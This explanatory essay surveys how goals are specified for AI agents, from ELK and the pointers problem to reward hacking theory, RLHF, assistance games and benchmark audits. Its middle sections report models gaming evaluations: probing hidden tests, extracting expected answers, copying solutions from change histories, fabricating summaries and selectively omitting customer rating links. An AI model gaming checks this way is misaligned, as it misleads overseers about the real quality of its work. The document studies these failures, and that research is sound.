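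The corridor is also an easier case than the cloth, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. Suppose the robot replaces its two-state model with a four-state model that tracks both whether the floor is clean and whether the sensor is covered. The method has to translate "dirty floor, covered sensor" into one of the old states, or a mixture of them. The sensor always reads "clean" in this new state. The old "clean" state predicts that reading with probability 0.9 and the old "dirty" state with probability 0.2, so comparing observations favours "clean". The robot would then understand that a cloth blocks the sensor and still value covering it. The method also compares the effects of actions, which might outweigh this. But de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their labels, so the method can't use the label "dirty" to match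 the states.

### Utility without complete worlds

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions whether an agent needs a utility function on the states of a model at all. He rejects computable utility functions of complete worlds partly because a program can read only part of an infinite description. Even a simple wish, such as that somebody eventually presses a button, may then have no such function.

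Demski's alternative attaches values to events that the agent can think about, such as "somebody presses the button" or "the floor is clean". The main rule is that an event's value equals the probability-weighted average of the values of the different ways it can happen. Such an agent doesn't need a list of complete worlds, so it has none to replace when its theory of physics changes.

This helps with wishes about an unlimited future, but it doesn't tell the cleaning robot what to make of cloths. Suppose the event "the sensor reads clean" has a value of 0.82, and the robot then learns that one in ten such readings comes from a covered sensor. If it keeps the old value for the event as a whole, the values $x$ and $y$ of an uncovered and a covered "clean" reading have to satisfy

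$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.82$$

The values 0.80 and 1.00 fit this equation, and so do 0.91 and 0. A robot with one pair of values would look for a cloth, and a robot with the other pair would avoid it. The robot can determine the right values if it still has the event "the floor is clean", with a value of 1, because a covered reading is then worth the probability that the floor is clean. Demski's view therefore makes the goal easier to define for an agent that already has the right concept, but it doesn't show a designer how to find that concept in a machine.

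### Pointing at what people mean

Finding the concept is hard even if the machine's model never changes, because the goal starts out in a person's model. John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world has a genocide in a distant country. Unless the AI points it out, he will probably miss it and rank that world about as highly as one without the genocide, which he would much prefer.

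He cares about a *latent variable*, something in his model of the world that he infers without observing it directly. Whether the floor is clean is also a latent variable, since the owner infers it from a quick look. She wants the floor to be clean, not merely to believe that it is, but what counts as "clean" depends on how she divides up the world. The robot's model may track particles and residues without any variable that matches hers. The observations may not determine her variable, and she may never have worked out its value for most of the house. A translation between two of the robot's own models, like de Blanc's, doesn't address this difficulty. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski adds that people use that name for several related issues, which makes it harder to say when a proposal has solved it.

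### Eliciting latent knowledge

An owner who can't find "clean floor" in the robot's model might ask the robot whether the floor is clean. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is hard. In its example, a vault protects a diamond. One AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner searches for actions after which the cameras will still show the diamond. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others put a screen in front of the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake.

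The predictor has to account for the screen to predict the camera's picture correctly, so information about the screen must be somewhere inside it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such information truthfully. The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. People supply the right answers for training in cases they can check.

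Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's information into plain answers. The other works out what a person viewing the camera footage would believe and reports that. If people label 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters can get all of them right. They disagree only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases nobody knows the right label. The second reporter may even be easier to learn, because it has to model people but doesn't have to translate unfamiliar concepts.

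The owner could check the reporter's answers against a sensor whose data the reporter never receives. A reporter that predicts what people conclude from the camera would fail this check whenever the two sensors disagree. But a third reporter could pass by predicting what people would conclude from both sensors, and it would be just as wrong about a plan that fools both.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a different approach, which doesn't require the machine to answer in human terms. Ordinarily, the predictor predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. The approach tries to identify this usual reason inside the predictor and raise an alarm whenever the same picture is predicted for another reason. For the cleaning robot, a "clean" reading normally depends on the floor, but once the cloth is in place, it depends on the cloth. The owner wouldn't need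 to know what a cloth is, only that the usual explanation no longer applies. However, "the same reason" needs an exact definition. A strict one might trigger the alarm for a harmless change, such as a new lamp, while one loose enough to avoid this might also fail to detect a screen.

Nobody has solved the general problem, and Lang and Forré still treated it as open in 2025. Recent work has made progress on easier questions. For example, Bangera and Gupta detected faulty reasoning from a language model's internal activity, which supports the idea that a model can contain usable information about its own errors. But they had planted the errors, so they had correct labels to train on. Those labels aren't available when a plan fools everyone who looks at it.

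The algorithm in *General agents contain world models* recovers an agent's world model from the choices the agent makes when given goals, so whoever runs the algorithm must already be able to describe the states those goals mention. It can show what the agent expects to happen in those states, but not which part of an unfamiliar model corresponds to a diamond.

Owners can create some of the missing labels by tampering with the sensor on purpose. They can cover the dirt sensor with a cloth a hundred times and record each time whether the floor was clean, which gives a reporter examples where the reading doesn't match the floor. These examples should expose a reporter that only repeats the reading. They can't rule out one that has learned to ignore the reading when a cloth covers the sensor, but still relies on it when the robot finds another way to make it wrong.

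## Turning a vague objective into a formal one

Suppose the robot's model has a variable for every condition its owner can describe. The robot now has an arm, and she asks it to tidy the living room. She still has to define which conditions make the room tidy, and her definition can have three kinds of defect.

The request may be ambiguous. "Tidy" could mean putting the toys in a box or arranging them on a shelf, and the person asking may not have decided which she wants. The formal version may also omit something. If she writes "no objects on the floor", a robot can satisfy the condition by throwing the toys away. Members of the household may also disagree, because one wants the sheet music left on the piano and another wants it in a drawer.

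Asking the owner can clear up an ambiguity, and an omission calls for another condition, which somebody has to think of first. But people can still disagree when everyone states their wishes exactly. Suppose Alice ranks three arrangements of the room A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, which violates the transitivity axiom, so no utility function can represent them. The household needs a procedure for deciding, such as taking turns, which more data about each person's preferences won't provide.

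### Can anyone write down a valuable goal?

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that for a very capable machine, writing a valuable goal by hand is difficult if not impossible. Suppose the goal is to find a process that removes cancer cells from a person's body without harming that person. The machine could still steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, because the goal doesn't rule this out. It might understand what its programmers meant, but that wouldn't give it a reason to care, just as knowing that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction doesn't stop people from using contraceptives.

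His main reason is geometrical. The best solution to an optimization problem tends to lie at the edge of what is possible, so anything the goal leaves out can end up at an extreme value. His example is an early proposal by Hibbard to train a program to recognize happy faces and voices, then build a machine to produce as much recognized happiness as possible. The highest count comes from vast numbers of tiny puppets that imitate happy people and take few resources to make, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. If the programmers require real people, the machine could drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains, because its goal is still to maximize the count.

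The same effect appears in a much simpler machine. Suppose the cleaning robot mops with $x$ litres of water, which removes a share $1 - 0.5^x$ of the dirt. Each litre also does 0.05 points of damage to the floorboards, which the formal goal leaves out. With four litres, the robot removes 94% of the dirt and the owner's true score is $0.94 - 0.20 = 0.74$. A robot with a ten-litre tank that maximizes the dirt removed will use all ten litres, and her score drops to 0.50. With a twenty-litre tank, it drops to zero. The goal is the same in each case, and the robot does more harm only because a larger tank lets it use more water.

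A natural reply is that many useful tasks don't require anyone to write down everything they value. A sorting program can only output a list, so it has no opportunity to harm anyone. The owner can similarly limit the robot to four litres of water, one room and one hour, then inspect the floor. Soares's argument is about machines that search an enormous range of plans. It assumes that human values are fragile, meaning that getting one part wrong could destroy almost everything of value, and he leaves the defence of that thesis to others. He also calls machines that optimize less forcefully a promising line of research.

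The reply is right about sorting but is weaker when the designer can't list what the machine might use. Soares recalls an algorithm whose task was to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. In a simulation containing everything the designers thought relevant, it would have produced a normal oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The task had a clear limit and an easy check, but a design that nobody wanted passed the check.

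### Software tests as a stand-in for a request

People rely on bounded tasks and automatic checks more in programming than in any other field. Someone describes a bug or a feature in ordinary words, and a program counts as doing what they asked if it passes a set of tests. The tests are a formal substitute for a vague request, and they can reject good programs or accept bad ones.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 such tasks from open-source projects. An AI model receives a problem description and the existing code, and changes the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests check the fix, and others check that everything else still works. OpenAI created the collection in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each candidate problem, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an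 audit of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one request was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs use Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the request, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

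The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model might fail. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500.

Tests that require unstated details favour models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, so its success on that task is evidence of memory more than of programming skill.

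OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks), while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the collection because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

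Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were unflagged or cleared. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 came from broken tasks. Some of these may be incomplete solutions, because the faults included tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the collection, and the agents in 4.1%.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI system could write better tests from the description. The researchers gave four coding agents 291 requirements from real projects. For each, an agent received the requirement in words, the surrounding code and a reference program that might or might not meet the requirement. It had to write general checks and situations in which to run them. The researchers then ran the checks on a program that broke the requirement, a correct program, and others that differed from the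 correct one only in ways the requirement allowed.

The best agent's checks gave the right verdict on all these programs for at most 63% of the requirements. The agents usually caught the bad program, but they also rejected good ones because their checks copied what the reference program happened to do. When the reference program broke the requirement, the share of right verdicts fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. The true figures may be worse, because Zhong and colleagues could try only a few programs for each requirement, and checks that passed might misjudge others.

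### Scoring well without doing the task

*Specification gaming* exploits the other kind of faulty test, the kind that accepts bad work. It makes the score depend on which ways of getting a high score count, something the designer may not have decided in advance.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had to make this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the model completes half the time. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same software. The estimate depends enormously on what one does with these attempts:

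| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often models cheat.

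*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigates what causes gaming, using eight settings built so that a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to summarize articles, but one file is empty, and the model has learned that the scoring program checks only that every answer is present and in the right format. Inventing a summary counts as gaming. In another, the model works in customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The paper measures how much more often the model leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, because accidental omissions should affect both equally.

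Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In all four pairs that compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the later version gamed more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would become between 13% and 27%. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The difference may be because the training on checked answers had included a lot of code.

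Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the untrained models didn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced gaming substantially but didn't end it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues conclude that gaming is a fundamental problem with this kind of training. Gaming rose in all four pairs, which supports a causal link, though the pairs also differ in the data and methods their makers used.

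Other evidence suggests caution about any single cheating rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's cheating rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates two earlier studies of this behaviour as a consistent but weak positive signal, because they relied on artificial training conditions or particular prompts.

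### When one reward can safely replace another

A designer would like to know in advance whether a simplified goal invites gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the substitute. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

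$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, raising the substitute can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1 point, a substitute that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. But a substitute that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe. The kitchen is worth only 1 point, so leaving it out can produce a tie but can't reverse the order of two plans. Ignoring small differences can also be safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the robot can treat them as equal. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, it can't, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

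These safe cases disappear if the robot can randomize. For example, the substitute that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives 0.5 points for cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and none for cleaning only the kitchen. The true values of these plans are 0.5 and 1, so the substitute ranks the worse plan higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values every policy equally. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. In the space of these frequencies, there is a direction in which the value under each reward increases. The available policies fill a region with volume, so unless the two directions coincide,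 some small step improves the substitute and makes the true value worse. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that randomize only a little, doesn't help, because those sets have volume too.

For finite sets of policies, which have no volume, the original theorem is that every reward has a safe substitute that isn't trivial and doesn't give exactly the same ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. If the policies differ only in how often the robot cleans one room, any reward that doesn't rate them all equally ranks them by that frequency, upwards or downwards, so it gives the true ranking or its exact reverse. The paper also proves a counterpart of the main theorem for world models. Over large sets of policies, an imperfect model that changes the ranking without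 making every policy equal will reverse the order of some pair.

The theorem makes the reply to Soares more precise. A simple goal can be safe if the agent has few options, but it becomes unsafe as the options multiply. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for a person's broad values when the agent can choose any policy. They recommend limiting the policies or the amount of optimization, or using methods that don't optimize a reward.

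But their definition is very demanding, as they acknowledge. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because it ranks a policy that leaves the plates dirty and solves climate change below one that washes them. This flaw doesn't matter for a dishwashing robot, which can't solve climate change anyway. A reward can also be hackable without the agent ever finding the harmful policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which applies to substitutes that correlate with the true reward. Such a substitute is hackable only if its best policy does worse than a reference policy, such as the one already in use. The robot with the ten-litre tank has a true score of 0.50, so it would count as a failure only if the policy already in use scored higher, say 0.6. The paper proves that its method, which uses feedback to correct a faulty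 reward, avoids hacking in this sense.

### Learning the goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices between pairs of behaviours take the place of a written reward. If $s_i$ is the behaviour that a person preferred in comparison $i$ and $s_i'$ is the other one, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_i \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_\theta(s_i) - G_\theta(s_i'))}}$$

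Here $G_\theta$ is the return that a network with parameters $\theta$ predicts. People also compare some of the agent's new attempts as it trains. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder.

The main failure occurs when the agent behaves in ways the comparisons don't cover and the network has to extrapolate, as the reward model for the simulated robot arm did. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the learned score and the true score rise together at first, then the true score suddenly collapses while the learned score keeps rising. This can happen even if every comparison is correct, but the problem is worse when judges see too little of the work.

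Correct comparisons can also fit more than one goal, as with the robot that learned to vacuum under the window. Soares wants a system that notices when its examples are ambiguous and asks about the ambiguity. Choosing the questions is also hard, because the system might spend a week asking whether people care about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and its programmers might lose interest before it asks something more important, such as whether happy people need brains.

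### Treating the written goal as evidence

Designers have usually tested the rewards they write in only a few situations. *Inverse reward design* treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as definitive. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes this as viewing reward functions as observations of the designer's intent.

The inputs are the written reward $\tilde r$, the environment the designer had in mind, and a prior probability for each possible true reward $r^*$. Let $\pi_{\tilde r}$ be the policy that the written reward leads to in that environment, and let $J_{r^*}$ measure its true value there. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour:

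$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(r^*)\,P(\tilde r \mid r^*), \qquad P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta J_{r^*}(\pi_{\tilde r})}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer.

Suppose the owner wrote the cleaning robot's reward in a house without rugs. The reward has no term for rugs, so a robot that takes it literally values steaming a rug at 0. But in that house, the robot would have behaved the same way whatever rugs were worth, so the written reward is no evidence about rugs and the robot keeps its prior beliefs. Suppose it thinks steaming a rug is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10. In a new house, steaming across a rug would save time worth 2 points. The average value is still 2, so a robot that maximizes the average steams the rug. A cautious robot that looks at the worst plausible reward calculates a value of −8 and goes around the rug.

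In the original 2017 experiments, a simulated robot encountered lava that its designer hadn't considered when writing the reward. It entered the lava less often when it planned cautiously than when it took the reward literally. But planning cautiously also makes a robot avoid too much, like the one that avoids every room its owner never inspects. The method can't find the true reward if the prior doesn't include it.

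### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, the person and the robot both try to maximize the same reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and learns from what the person does, so requests, corrections and even silence can be evidence about $\theta$. The solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

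Like the value learner that looks for its owner's note, the robot has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it could wax the floor, which is worth 2 points with probability 0.8 but does 4 points of damage with probability 0.2. Waxing without asking is worth $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. If it asks first, and the owner refuses whenever waxing would do damage, the expected value is 1.6. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, then

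$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0),$$

so leaving the decision to a person who knows $U$ and chooses correctly never lowers the expected value, as long as asking is free.

But people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $1.6 - 2.4e$. This is less than 0.8 when $e$ is above one third, so the robot calculates that it does better by ignoring her. A robot that wrongly believes her error rate is this high will stop asking, even if she is nearly always right. The method therefore depends on a good model of how the person's behaviour relates to what she wants.

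Finding the solution is also difficult when there are many possible goals. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. People who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. Every goal was an arrangement of blocks, so the researchers could describe all the possible goals before they started.

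### Rubrics scored by a language model

For written work, a designer can break a vague standard into a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and have a language model judge each one. The inputs are a request, an answer and the criteria with their points. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the model judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

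A rubric can also subtract points for faults. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 conversations. When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 32% and its o3 model scored 60%. Researchers can use such criteria to measure progress on questions that have no single right answer.

A rubric turns one vague judgement into several narrower ones, but the judging model can still be wrong about each of them, and training will favour answers that exploit its mistakes. The rubric can also omit something important, such as truthfulness. Suppose the owner wants a letter asking the manufacturer to pay for her damaged varnish, and the rubric gives 5 points for describing the damage, 3 for asking for a specific sum and 2 for politeness. A letter that adds a false claim about a ruined carpet can still get all 10 points.

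Skalse and colleagues' robot example suggests, as a rough rule, that a goal can safely omit details as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes. The rubric for the letter to a manufacturer fails this test because it includes politeness but omits honesty, which clearly matters more. Adding a criterion for honesty fixes this, but someone has to notice the omission first.

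### Refining a logical specification automatically

Sometimes the goal is already formal but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (December 2025) presents AutoSpec, a method for refining such goals. It takes an environment, a logical specification, a learning algorithm and the probability of success the designer wants. The specification consists of tasks such as "reach this region while avoiding that one", joined by "then" and "or". AutoSpec represents it as a graph in which the points are regions and the arrows are the tasks of getting from one region to the next.

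When the learner does badly on an arrow, AutoSpec looks at its successful and failed attempts and tries four repairs in turn:

1. It shrinks the target to the part that the agent has reached, or enlarges the area to avoid.
2. It adds an intermediate stop, based on the midpoints of successful attempts.
3. It restricts the starting region to places from which the agent has succeeded.
4. It looks for a detour through another region in the graph.

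AutoSpec keeps the first repair that brings the arrow's success rate above the threshold. For example, one target region in a house with nine rooms included a blocked room that the agent couldn't leave. Removing that room from the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. On a task with 100 rooms, refinement raised the success rate from almost zero to about 60%. In a version with random walls and targets, refinement raised it from 20% to about 60%, and the average running time increased from about 240 to 390 seconds.

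AutoSpec can make these repairs only from successful attempts. When another learning algorithm spread its practice over all the arrows at once, the agent never succeeded on some of them, so AutoSpec could make no repairs. No method can find a suitable refinement in every case where one exists, because the general problem is undecidable.

Any course of events that satisfies the refined specification provably satisfies the original too. This keeps AutoSpec from changing the task, but it also means that the method can't be relied on to correct a wrong one. If the owner wrote "reach the kitchen" and forgot to mention the vase in the hall, the refined specification may still allow a route that breaks the vase, because AutoSpec uses evidence about what the agent can achieve, not about what the owner wants.

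### How well non-experts write goals and rewards

Many of these methods aim to spare people from writing formal goals. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can write them. In their study, a *goal* is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office", and a reward function gives points for taking a certain action while a certain fact is true.

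In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour they had seen. The order varied from person to person. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts, and ran value iteration on each reward function to find out what the robot would do. Another 15 people read a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos matched it.

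| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos that showed when facts became false | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with points for facts alone | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93% | 91% |

Goals scored low in the main study mostly because people listed facts that had been true along the way but were false by the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had since put it down. A reward function can give points for such a step, but a goal about the final state can't include it. When the videos showed which facts had become false, the difference in scores between goals and reward functions largely disappeared. Rani and colleagues conclude that people are about equally good at using the two forms.

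People nevertheless preferred goals. Of those who wrote specifications, 87% found goals easier. They took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward function, and they rated the workload as 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. An interface that seems easy can therefore mislead people into thinking they have expressed themselves correctly.

The study was small, and the follow-up with improved videos had only five participants. They wrote 15 specifications of each kind, so the gap between 73% and 67% is a single specification. The tasks involved no chance events and only six or seven facts. They also had no ambiguity, disagreement or hidden information, since participants could watch the exact behaviour they had to describe. Even so, more than half of the specifications in the main study were wrong, which suggests that people can make serious mistakes in formalizing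 a goal even when they know precisely what they want.

### Exact proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring an unlikely fault in the checker. But the program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

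Take the twin prime conjecture, a famous open problem. It claims that there are infinitely many primes $p$ for which $p + 2$ is also prime. Written formally, for every number $N$ there is a larger $p$ such that both are prime:

$$\forall N\; \exists p > N\;\; \big(\text{prime}(p) \wedge \text{prime}(p+2)\big)$$

A translator might read "primes $p$ for which" as "if $p$ is prime, then" and write

$$\forall N\; \exists p > N\;\; \big(\text{prime}(p) \rightarrow \text{prime}(p+2)\big).$$

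This version has a one-line proof. Any even number greater than both $N$ and 2 works, because it isn't prime, so the "if" part is false and the whole implication is true. A program that searched for proofs would find this one quickly, and the checker would rightly accept it, but nobody would learn anything about twin primes.

Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers include 0, so a version of Fermat's last theorem that omits the word "positive" is false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5$ is 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean.

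Such mistakes are common even in standard benchmarks. In 2025, Azim Ospanov and colleagues compared the formal and ordinary-language versions of the competition problems in miniF2F, which is used to test programs that prove theorems, and found discrepancies in more than half of them.

If a trusted formal version already exists, a computer can help check a new one against it. Zhong and colleagues describe two test collections, Verina and CLEVER, that compare a model's formal specification with a reference version by trying to prove that one implies the other or that they are equivalent. A person wrote the reference version by hand, so the comparison is only as good as that translation. The proof can also be very hard. The wrong version of the twin prime conjecture is true, so proving it equivalent to the right version would mean proving the conjecture itself.

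Small examples are often a better check. For $N = 3$, the wrong formula accepts $p = 4$ because 4 isn't prime. Anyone who knows what a twin prime is can then see that the translation is wrong.
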